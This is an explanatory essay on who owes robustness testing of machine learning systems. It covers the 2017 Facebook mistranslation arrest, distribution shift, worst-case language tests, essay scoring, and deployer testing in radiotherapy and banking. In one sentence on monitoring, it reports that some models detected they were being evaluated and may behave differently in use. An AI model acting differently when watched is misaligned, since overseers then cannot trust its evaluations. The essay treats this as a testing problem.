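# Responsibility for Robustness Testing of Deployed Machine Learning Systems

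## What robustness testing is, and who could owe it

Robustness testing means checking whether a machine learning system still works when its inputs, users or surroundings change. Such a system learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell from its code how it will handle an unfamiliar input. It can score well on its developer's test data and still fail soon after release. People disagree about who should look for these failures in advance. Some give the job to the developer, the organisation that builds and supplies the system. Others give it to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, or to independent outsiders. Some doubt that any general duty to test exists.

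On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph to Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. His Arabic caption wished people good morning, but Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "hurt them". Police read those words together with the bulldozer, a vehicle that attackers had used before, and arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that no Arabic-speaking officer had looked at the post. The police noticed the mistake while questioning him and let him go.

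Facebook had just improved its translator. Its *transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* reports an average gain of 11 percent over the old system in BLEU, a standard score for translation accuracy. That average covered more than 2,000 translation directions, so nobody could have used it to predict how the new system would handle one colloquial Arabic greeting. Why the system mistranslated the greeting is still unknown. A commenter on *“Good morning” considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suspected that the phrase belongs to everyday speech and was missing from the training texts. Google's translator also got it wrong, producing "become them", so the problem was not unique to Facebook.

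### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and score the model on the part it has not seen. If the data come from a distribution P, the held-out score estimates the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] for pairs (X, Y) from P, where f is the model, X an input, Y the right answer, and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. This estimate may be very good for P, but once the system is in use, its inputs come from some other distribution, which the calculation does not include. The difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

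*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in both the training and held-out images. A clinic that used the model before a doctor had marked the skin would lose that clue.

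In their own experiments, they trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models had nearly equal scores on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Held-out accuracy therefore gives a developer little basis for choosing among such models.

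Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same problem in a milder form. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard benchmarks without changing the answers, by adding typos or stray spaces or by paraphrasing. Average scores fell by up to about 21 percent, and a single type of alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases. The most damaging word-level change lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percent over six benchmarks and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.3 percent, though GPT-5 was tested with its reasoning set to a minimum. Both models date from 2025, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

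Other measurements show smaller losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavily altering French text lowered the models' accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, which many users would never notice. But accuracy on clean text does not show which models will lose a little and which a lot. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The model most accurate on clean requests lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a close relative from the same family, though this ratio is rough because it comes from 500 sentences and one random draw of typos. Rankings of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are also unstable. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks, where 1 would mean the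 same order every time.

### Robustness and reliability

*Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2017 arrest as one reason for demanding better tests. It uses definitions from the IEEE, an engineering body that issues technical standards. The IEEE defines reliability as the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time", and robustness as the degree to which it can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

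Tan and colleagues prefer the term "reliability", and their reason affects who owes what. The definition of robustness classes unexpected input as "invalid" or "stressful", but a greeting in colloquial Arabic is neither, because it is how people ordinarily talk. To assess reliability, somebody has to specify the conditions of use, which for language software means the communities and language varieties it will encounter. However, whoever writes the specification can write it narrowly. If a developer specified only formal Arabic, a translation system could count as reliable without helping the construction worker.

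Robustness, in the broad sense, is how far a system keeps working correctly when inputs or conditions differ from those its developer built it for. Before testing it, somebody has to specify a range of changes and a tolerance, meaning the loss of performance that is still acceptable (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024). The tolerance is lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. One simple score divides accuracy on the altered inputs by accuracy on the originals, so 1 means no loss. Ben Braiek and Khomh's paper, *Machine Learning Robustness*, treats good performance on familiar data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

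Researchers do not use the word "robustness" consistently. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, analysed 560 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined". The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's internal parameters and does not mention inputs. A developer's claim that a system is robust therefore means little until the developer specifies which changes it covers and how much loss of performance is permitted.

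### Ordinary quality assurance, and what machine learning adds

Software engineers looked for defects long before machine learning became common. The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* uses "quality assurance" to mean everything people do to check a system against its requirements and its users' needs. Programmers run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Colleagues read each other's changes. Some checks cover how a team works, such as whether anyone tracks known bugs. Customers often take part too, through acceptance testing, in which clients or end users try out the whole system themselves.

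The chapter gives the example of a function that returns the next calendar date. Given 28 February 2020, it must return 29 February, and any other answer is a bug. The chapter's sample test for a trained model instead passes whenever accuracy exceeds 90 percent. Nobody can write down the right output for every possible sentence, so the test allows some errors without specifying which inputs they may affect. It would still pass if all of those errors affected speakers of one dialect. Tan and colleagues complained in 2021 that people still commonly equated testing with measuring held-out accuracy. Even for the calendar function, tests can find defects but never prove their absence, because they check only a few of the infinitely many ways a program can run.

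Robustness tests look for the errors that such a threshold hides, and what they look for depends on why the inputs might change. Often inputs change because conditions vary. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a sign-reading model trained on pictures from places where it rarely snows, which then has to read signs under heavy snow. In other cases, someone alters an input on purpose to make the model fail, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an attacker can make a model label a harmless mole as malignant by adding noise to the medical image that is too faint for a person to see. An attacker bears part of the blame for such a failure, but the construction worker had written ordinary Arabic, and nobody was trying to fool Facebook's software.

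Tests also differ in whether they measure average or worst-case performance. An average-case test estimates expected performance under one kind of variation, while a worst-case test searches the permitted variations for the one on which the system does worst. If a translator gets nine of ten equally common spellings of a greeting right, it scores 90 percent on the first test and zero on the second. Tan and colleagues, who set out a single short algorithm for both, point out that the average-case test requires data on how often each variation occurs, while the worst-case test requires only a list of possible variations. The average is good enough for someone skimming a friend's holiday posts, but a police force deciding whom to arrest has more reason to care about the worst case.

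Some failures will go undetected even if all of this happens before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. Many AI systems can answer the same input differently each time, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in use. Systems therefore also need monitoring, which means measuring their performance after they have gone into use. Facebook had a rudimentary version of this in 2017. A Language Log commenter noticed that the mistranslated caption carried a link inviting readers to rate the translation.

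Monitoring cannot replace testing, however. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated vehicles. A company with more cars on the road has more chances to crash, so a raw crash count reflects both how well the cars drive and how much they drive. The reports are useful for spotting incidents, but they cannot be used to rank one company's system against another's without data on miles driven and road conditions.

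### Who could owe it, and in what sense

In the 2017 case, Facebook was the developer. The police were an unusual deployer, since they used in their own work a feature that Facebook offered for reading posts. Researchers are less directly involved because they invent the methods and benchmarks that developers later use, though their work can reach products quickly. Facebook's engineers wrote that one newer translation design went from the company's research lab into production in under three months. Third-party evaluators, such as auditors or academics independent of both developer and deployer, could have tested the translator, and policymakers could have required somebody to test it.

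Tan and colleagues call anyone affected by a system's predictions a stakeholder, and they reserve the word actor for people with influence over its design, testing or release. The man was a stakeholder but had no such influence. How the actors should divide the work is unsettled even for monitoring, which nearly everybody favours. Rao and colleagues, drawing on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question.

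One of these parties could owe testing morally, professionally or legally. A moral duty is owed to the people a failure would hurt, whether or not any contract or statute mentions them. A professional duty comes with membership of an occupation. *Engineers’ Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility has long been a major theme of engineering ethics, and fellow engineers can fault a colleague who broke no law. Tan and colleagues make a professional claim when they argue that language engineering should match aerospace, where reliability testing is established practice. A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce. In negligence cases, conduct breaches that duty if it falls below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects.

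An argument for one kind of duty does not necessarily support another. Someone may think that Facebook owed Arabic speakers a better test and still oppose a statute requiring one, perhaps because the statute would also apply to a student's hobby project.

Lawyers also distinguish prospective responsibility, which concerns preventing bad outcomes and producing good ones, from retrospective responsibility for what has already happened, which is the basis for blame and punishment. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a study of how people judge causes, takes this distinction from the legal scholar Peter Cane. Philosophers usually call the two kinds forward-looking and backward-looking. Within the forward-looking kind, *The Food Warden*, a study of safety in synthetic biology, credits the philosopher Robert Goodin with a further distinction between duties, which prescribe actions, and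 responsibilities, which prescribe outcomes. A developer with a duty to run a certain dialect test has fulfilled it once it has run the test. If the developer has a responsibility to see that dialect speakers come to no harm, it may have to do much more, or something different.

Blame is harder to establish. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, lists the usual conditions for backward-looking responsibility: freedom of action, capacity, causality, wrongdoing and foreseeability. The police meet them fairly easily, since they could have asked an Arabic speaker. Foreseeability is the difficult condition for Facebook, because its engineers could have foreseen mistranslations in general, but probably not this one, and certainly not the arrest.

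Foreseeability depends on knowledge, and testing is one of the main ways to get it. An organisation that never tests knows less about how its system fails and, on a simple reading of the conditions, is less to blame when it fails. Blame can also discourage testing in another way. *Varieties of responsibility*, on innovators' obligations, treats it as evident that holding people responsible for product failures makes them less willing to learn about defects. Both problems ease if the forward-looking responsibility includes finding out how the system fails, because an organisation that chose not to investigate has then already done something wrong, whatever it failed to foresee.

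## The case that developers owe testing as ordinary quality assurance

Tan and colleagues compare language software to household appliances. People expect a kettle not to give them a dangerous electric shock, and they don't think they should have to ask for this when they buy one. On this view, looking for failures under changed conditions is part of making the product, so the developer owes it whether or not anyone has requested it. The argument has four steps:

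1. Engineers in established fields test their products before release against the conditions those products will foreseeably meet.
2. Machine learning systems now affect people's lives as seriously as many of those products do.
3. Developers can foresee that their systems will sometimes fail when inputs vary, and they can find some of the failures in advance.
4. A developer that releases such a system without looking for these failures therefore takes less care than engineers ordinarily take.

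The argument concerns developers in particular because they can still change the system before anyone depends on it.

### How far the comparison with other engineering goes

Drug companies test a new medicine in stages before large numbers of patients take it, and aircraft designers run simulations before they risk anyone's life. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses both examples. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator requires tests of aircraft sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, and that its target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

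These practices prove little by themselves, since nobody would demand aviation-grade testing of a program that suggests films. The comparison holds only where the reason for testing also applies. Passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, and they cannot inspect it beforehand. A student whose exam a computer marks is in much the same position. Tan and colleagues accept that heavy regulation of every application could slow innovation, and they want the effort to rise with the potential for harm. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) likewise addresses uses where people need guarantees about real-world behaviour. The argument therefore supports a duty to test systems that can do serious damage, but gives much less reason to test the rest.

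The history of these fields complicates the comparison. The car industry at first blamed accidents on human error, and the response was driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Weidinger and colleagues describe how, as fatal crashes increased, Ralph Nader and other campaigners won a federal safety law in 1966 that led to a national testing agency. The agency estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. A developer could reply that careful testing was not ordinary among carmakers until the law made it so, and that machine learning has no such custom to fall short of. But the lack of a custom did not make cars any safer before 1966. At most, the reply shows that developers may need a law to make them test, even though they already had good reason to.

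The claim about foresight is easier to defend. Ordinary care requires foreseeing only the kind of failure, so it makes no difference that Facebook's engineers could not have foreseen the arrest. A kettle maker tests the insulation without knowing which customer will have wet hands. Developers have also had plenty of warning that the wording of a request affects how well a model performs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older result in which the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored only 9.38 percent on the worst wording of a request, 45 percentage points below its score on the best wording of the same request. Newer models do better, but Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy still fell fairly steadily as they added more typos to each question. Such failures are not hard to find either, since a typical run of the Romanou team's test on an open-weight model took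 five to fifteen minutes on a single graphics processor.

### What a single accuracy score hides

A developer could respond by collecting test data that match the place where the system is used. Rostamzadeh and colleagues think this would help but not be enough, because any single accuracy score leaves out things an engineer would want to know. They say the usual practice has six shortcomings, but they describe only five.

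An average test score treats all examples as equal. If people appear in only a few of the test images, a model can do badly on images of people and still score well. The score also ignores context, such as whether a pedestrian is standing next to the stop sign that the model has to detect. All failures count the same, so mistaking a person for an animal lowers the score no more than mistaking a cat for a dog. Rare but severe faults barely affect the average, and the score gives nobody a reason to look for a pattern among the errors.

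The other two complaints are about how developers organise their work. Researchers had invented tests for fairness and for unusual inputs, but developers treated them as extras, even for critical systems. Developers also had no standard way to tell a buyer which tests a model had passed and failed. These two complaints best fit the idea of testing as ordinary quality assurance. Even a moderately sized software project takes hundreds of hours of staff time to write test cases, run them and record the results, and some people make a career of this work.

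Rostamzadeh and colleagues recall a 1986 article in which Guida and Mauri proposed testing a language system both on a random sample of inputs and on many different wordings of the same sentence. The success of statistical methods in the 1990s arguably led language researchers to rely on random samples alone.

### A general test, and the six steps around it

Tan and colleagues propose a test that also uses rewordings, but has a program produce them. They compare it to boundary value testing, in which software engineers check a program at the edges of the range it must handle. For a function that returns the next calendar date, the edges include 28 February and 31 December. Anyone can work these out from a calendar, but a program has to search for the inputs that make a large language model fail.

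The tester begins by choosing a dimension, meaning one way in which inputs vary in the real world, such as spelling. For each input x in a test set X, the program draws a set C(x) of candidate variants along that dimension. It runs the system M on every candidate c and uses a scoring function S to compare the output with the desired answer y′. The average-case and worst-case tests differ only in what happens to these scores:

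Average case: r = (1/|X|) Σₓ mean of S(y′, M(c)) over all c in C(x)

Worst case: r = (1/|X|) Σₓ minimum of S(y′, M(c)) over all c in C(x)

The worst-case test is restricted to one dimension. Without that restriction, it would be an ordinary adversarial attack, which may change spelling, grammar and vocabulary at once and produce a sentence nobody would write. If the system fails on such a sentence, the developer learns little about how it treats dialect speakers.

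The worst-case test addresses only part of Rostamzadeh and colleagues' objection. It takes the worst variant of each input and then averages over the inputs, so a failure on a holiday greeting counts as much as a failure on a medical instruction. To account for severity, a developer has to weight the inputs or set a separate limit for the dangerous ones.

Someone also has to choose the dimensions and decide what counts as passing. Tan and colleagues made the algorithm part of a procedure called DOCTOR, named after its six steps: define the requirements, operationalise the dimensions, construct the tests, test the system, observe it in use, and refine the requirements.

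To define the requirements, experts and advocates for the affected people agree on the dimensions, the measure of performance and the passing thresholds. They also ask whether the system should exist at all. Operationalising a dimension means making it concrete enough for a program to generate examples. "Gender" is too vague, but "gender pronouns" will do. The paper recommends tests that need no access to the model's internal parameters, so that people outside the development team can write some of them. When the system passes, the developer can publish its average-case and worst-case results on its model card, a short public description of a model and its intended uses. After release, the developer monitors the system's effects on people through panels of those likely to be affected or, in a small team, an online form, and then updates the tests.

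The threshold is the hardest part to settle. Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, describes a European technology lab whose developers ran repeated tests and extensive benchmarks on a chatbot and still did not know when its performance was "good enough". Under DOCTOR, ethicists set the threshold in consultation with the other experts and the affected groups, and the recommended measure is the relative gap between average-case and worst-case performance. Used alone, this measure could favor the worse system. A system that scores 60 percent on average and 57 percent in the worst case has a gap of 5 percent, while one that scores 98 and 90 percent has a gap of about 8 percent, despite being far better on both scores. The threshold therefore also needs an absolute minimum.

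### Marking essays in Singapore

Tan and colleagues illustrate the first step with an imaginary case in which Singapore's education ministry sets reliability requirements for all software that marks students' essays. Many people in Singapore do not speak English at home, but schools teach every subject except languages in English. Fluency in the prestigious variety of English is also associated with higher social status. A marking system that reacts to the wrong features of an essay could therefore keep poorer students off the university courses they want. The worry has some precedent, since studies of an automated scorer for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, found that it gave some groups, including African American men, lower marks than human graders did.

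Whether a change in the text should change the mark depends on what the test is for:

| Change in the answer | History essay, marked for content | Test of grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | No change | Lower mark |
| Misspelling of ordinary words | No change | No change |
| Simpler vocabulary | No change | No change |
| More words, same content | No change | No change |
| Clues to the student's gender or ethnicity | No change | No change |

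The same typo generator could therefore be a fair test of one scorer and a meaningless test of another. The grammar column also requires a judgment that no test can make. The paper defines an error by the variety of English the student is expected to use, so somebody has to decide whether a sentence pattern from colloquial Singapore English is a mistake. In the example, the experts are teachers, linguists and computer scientists, and student unions or focus groups represent the students.

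The paper concedes that identifying possible dimensions is fairly straightforward but that ranking them is "a question of values and power". This weakens the comparison with ordinary engineering. People seldom dispute that a kettle should not shock its owner, but they may well disagree about whether to test a scorer first for dyslexic spelling or for the grammar of second-language speakers. The developer can be responsible for running the test without having any special authority to decide which comes first.

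A developer could build on existing work. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) uses essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. That is enough to check whether a scorer is less accurate for one group than for another. According to the paper, this question has received little attention in essay scoring with large language models.

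### Team, company and regulator

Tan and colleagues argue for developers' responsibility, although a ministry writes the requirements in their main example. They want three sets of tests, each written independently and with a different owner. The development team would run detailed tests throughout its work to find weaknesses and learn which design changes help. The company would run broader tests on all its products, perhaps through a red team, a group of employees who look for faults in their own company's systems. It would do this before major releases, during regular audits and after incidents, and could also test running systems at random. A regulator would check for a minimum standard when certifying a product or auditing it from outside, and would set a higher standard for high-risk uses.

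Two of the three owners are inside the company, so developers would still do most of the testing. The regulator's tests would stay hidden from them, partly so the public can trust the results and partly so nobody can tune a system to pass. Rabanser and colleagues have the same concern about their own reliability scores. A developer could improve the scores without fixing the underlying faults, or take a good result as permission to release too early.

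### From 95 percent to 60 percent

Suppose an essay scorer gives the right mark to 95 percent of all variants, and every essay has ten variants, for example ten ways of spelling the same answer. If each variant fails independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The scorer gets 95 percent on the average-case test and about 60 percent on the worst-case test. To reach 95 percent on the worst-case test, it would have to be right on about 99.5 percent of variants.

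In practice, a scorer's results on variants of the same essay are correlated, because the variants share most of their text. An argument that is hard to follow stays hard to follow in every spelling. Suppose instead that the scorer never fails on 90 percent of essays and gets each variant of the remaining 10 percent right half the time. Its average is still 95 percent, but it now gets all ten variants right for about 90 percent of essays, because the failures are concentrated in the same essays. In general, if the average over ten variants is 95 percent, the worst-case result can be anywhere from 50 percent, when no essay has more than one failure, to 95 percent, when the scorer fails on either all of an essay's variants or none.

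Romanou and colleagues measured how much the failures pile up in language models. They recorded whether a model answered each benchmark question correctly under each alteration, and split the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance that comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and V_prompt is the variance that comes from the same question going right in one wording and wrong in another. If all questions were equally hard and the wordings independent, almost all the variance would be V_prompt. Its share was roughly half in most of the open-weight models and somewhat more than a quarter in the commercial models. Even these shares may be too high, because each test ran only once and V_prompt therefore also includes random variation in a model's answers. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too low for a model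 with a 95 percent average. But a developer who knows only the average cannot tell by how much, and has to count how often all the variants succeed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting that count for repeated trials of the same task.

Dependence between failures can concentrate the harm on particular people. If failures cluster on certain essays, the same students lose marks however they spell their answers, and those students may share a first language. Dependence also weakens the popular safeguard of having one AI system check another. If two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors independently, both miss an error only 0.25 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the real figure could be much closer to 5 percent.

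### Is the worst-case score a lower bound?

Tan and colleagues write that performance on the examples their search finds is "a valid lower bound" for the chosen dimension. If so, a developer could promise that the system will never do worse than its test score under that kind of variation. This holds only if the search includes the worst variant. Let V(x) be all the permitted variants of x, and C(x) the ones that the program actually tries. Since C(x) is a part of V(x),

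minimum over C(x) ≥ minimum over V(x).

The search can miss the worst variant, so its result is at least as high as the true worst-case score, and usually higher. If the translator fails on one spelling in ten, a test that tries five of the ten at random misses the bad one half the time and then gives the translator a perfect score. The paper makes the same objection to tests that people write by hand, whose examples are "unlikely to be the worst-case examples for the model". A good search algorithm narrows the gap, and the program can try every option on a short list such as gender pronouns, but spelling and paraphrase have far too many variants to try them all.

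Testing only one alteration at a time can badly underestimate how far a model's accuracy may fall. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, some pairs lowered the accuracy of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B by up to about 45 percent, much more than single alterations did. The order of the two alterations also mattered.

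Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, make a similar claim about a real scorer. Their employer, Acuity Insights, built it on OpenAI's GPT-5 models to mark short answers about teamwork and other professional skills, so spelling should not affect the mark. They altered characters at random in 545 student answers. The average mark hardly moved until they had altered more than about 30 percent of the characters, by which point a person could barely read the text. At 50 percent, it fell from 3.11 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. Walsh and Ivan call the random errors a "worst-case" and the result a lower bound on robustness, arguing that random errors lack the predictable patterns of human misspelling.

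Patterned errors can be harder for a machine, however. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes a French essay whose writer systematically wrote è for e. A native speaker could read it easily, but the system had trouble. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) makes the same point about children who spell words by their sound. The Acuity scorer might cope well with both, but a test with random typos cannot show whether it does. Its results are also averages, in which one student's undeserved extra point cancels another's undeserved loss. About 80 percent of the students in the sample spoke English at or near a native level, so the study is weak evidence of how the scorer would perform in a place like Singapore.

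Synthetic tests may also make the score too low, if the program produces variants that no real user would write. Tan and colleagues concede that their tests may miss "the nuances of reality", and doubt that anyone could guarantee that generated sentences are really African American English. Linguists or speakers of the dialect can check the failures that a search finds, and any failure on a sentence they accept as realistic is a real fault. Such checks are enough to support the claim that developers can detect some failures in advance, but not to certify that no others exist.

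### General-purpose models

In 2021 Tan and colleagues left raw language models out of their proposal because it was unclear how to evaluate their performance. They expected certification to apply to complete systems with a definite job, such as answering customers' enquiries. Developers now sell general-purpose models directly to the public, and people use them for jobs nobody listed in advance. An argument that excluded these models would miss much of what developers release.

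Weidinger and colleagues explain that the extension is difficult because developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure, and because new risks may emerge over a long series of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical engineering definition of reliability does not yet fit AI agents. That definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands on the system, and fixed limits on the conditions of use. An agent that can visit any web page and follow any instruction has none of these. If that is right, developers of agents cannot simply match aerospace practice, even if they want to.

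Rabanser and colleagues conclude that developers should measure what they can now, as software engineers counted defects before they had a theory of them. They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times and also faced five paraphrases of the instructions, changed data formats, and tools that had a 20 percent chance of failing. Most agents coped well with the failing tools and changed formats, but their ability to handle paraphrases varied widely, and the latest models were modestly better at it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose considerably. The evidence is thin in places because the study used only two benchmarks, one of which supplied just 26 tasks after 24 of the original 50 were found to contain errors.

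Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is also reliable, but they reject the objection that improving accuracy short of that makes reliability testing unnecessary. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 percent of tasks. If one always fails on the same recognisable tasks, its owner can give those to a person, but if the other fails unpredictably, its owner can't. Very high average accuracy does limit the worst case, since a model that averages 99.9 percent over ten variants of a request must score at least 99 percent on each. But a popular model receives far more than ten wordings of a common request, and when an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody is there to catch a rare mistake. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ask for more reliability as agents act more independently. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate a less reliable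 one.

It is also unclear exactly what the developer should test. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed. They conclude that the evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use, and that someone must retest the affected parts whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. The developer of the language model may never see that configuration.

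Other recent papers support this view. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that nobody can define the relevant variations universally, because they depend on the use, the data and the model. In medical imaging, for example, they include the make of scanner and the radiation dose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) would limit conclusions about robustness to the domain and conditions the auditors assessed. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, finds that gains under one kind of distribution shift do not reliably transfer to others. Good results in one area are therefore a poor substitute for testing in another. The survey recommends that developers disclose the domains they support, the failures they know of and the changes that should prompt a new evaluation.

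The developer of a general-purpose model can do that much, and can also test the model on the uses it advertises and on variation that occurs almost everywhere, such as typos, paraphrases and dialects. It cannot test how the model will handle one hospital's abbreviations in records the developer has never seen.

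## The case that the organisation using a system must test it on site

The argument for a deployer's duty to test starts from its access to local data. A hospital can run a model on its own records, including abbreviations the developer has never seen. A robustness test also needs a range of changes and a tolerance, and both depend on where the model is used. Only the hospital knows which scanners it owns, which patients it treats, who reads the model's output and how many false alarms a night shift can handle, and it also decides whether to use the model.

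*Geometric and dosimetric evaluation for breast and regional nodal auto‐segmentation structures* describes a clinic that assessed commercial software for outlining organs on scans before radiotherapy. The software's definition of the chest wall differed from that of one of the clinic's physicians, so staff had to redraw outlines by hand before they could compare the software's work with the physician's. A developer that scored the software against its own definition would not have noticed the difference.

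Some people conclude that deployers should carry most of the responsibility. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites a comment from the Center for Data Innovation that operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". But NTIA holds both developers and deployers accountable, because developers know things about a model that nobody downstream can find out. That seems right, because the argument from context shows that a developer's tests are not enough but gives the developer no reason to skip them.

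### Radiation oncology

Radiotherapy clinics have long divided the work this way. The vendor of a linear accelerator, the machine that produces the treatment beam, has it certified as a medical device. Under *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b* (Krauss, Balik and colleagues, 2023), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the clinic's medical physicist then records how the machine performs at installation and checks it daily, monthly and yearly for deviations.

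The tests a clinic needs depend on the treatments it gives. A clinic that treats only prostate cancer may be able to check the movements of its treatment couch with a ruler, but one that treats small targets in the brain and tilts the couch as well as sliding it needs a much more precise instrument. The vendor should supply tests for the parts unique to its machine, but the physicist has to verify those tests independently before relying on them.

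Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, propose the same division for machine learning. The vendor would document how it tested the model's robustness, and the clinic would apply a method that the physicists' association developed for radiotherapy:

1. Staff draw a map of the whole process, from the scan to the treatment.
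2. They list the ways each step could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs (O), how severe it is (S) and how hard it is to detect (D). Its priority is O × S × D.
3. They draw a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. An "or" joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" joins causes that must coincide.
4. They add checks where the scores and the tree show the greatest need, and then repeat the analysis.

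In the paper's invented example, a model marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians decide on the treatment. A hardware failure has a priority of 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a model's lack of robustness has a priority of 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. But the patient gets a wrong prescription only if the model errs and the physicians also miss the error. Only the deployer can change how physicians review the model's output, and a careful review that lowered the detection score (D) from 10 to 3 would reduce the priority to 72 without any change to the model.

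However, Mercolli and colleagues admit that the scores are guesses and question whether it makes sense to multiply them. Krauss and colleagues cite a survey in which 184 physicists scored the same 11 equipment failures and disagreed about the risks. Physician review also protects patients only if physicians actually check the tool's output, and they may stop checking once they trust the tool.

Machine learning also lacks the standard that accelerator physicists can measure against. A physicist can compare the dose in a water tank with the dose the clinic's planning software calculated, but the outline of a tumour has no such reference. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* cites a study in which colleagues reviewing treatment outlines for head and neck cancer recommended changes in 38.5 percent of cases. A clinic that tests outlining software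 must therefore first decide whose outlines count as correct.

### Banks and the models they buy

Banking offers a second precedent that deals directly with secret models. US regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions, finds that the new text keeps the core of the old one but is more explicitly based on risk and less prescriptive.

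The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a bank checks a model. The bank first works out what the model is for and how much depends on it, since similar models can carry different risks at different banks. If it bought the model, it learns what it can about the design, development data and past performance. Reviewers then validate the model, normally before its first use. If the bank cannot wait for validation, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. The reviewers need enough expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

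The guidance acknowledges that a vendor may refuse to reveal its code, data or method, but applies the same principles anyway. A bank can compare predictions with outcomes without seeing the code, by counting how many borrowers defaulted at each predicted level of risk. It never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, but that would be true even if it had written the model itself.

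This precedent is now a weaker example of a duty. The 2026 guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor management of models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents.

In November 2026 the OCC covered those systems separately in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses this name for what people had previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's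 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

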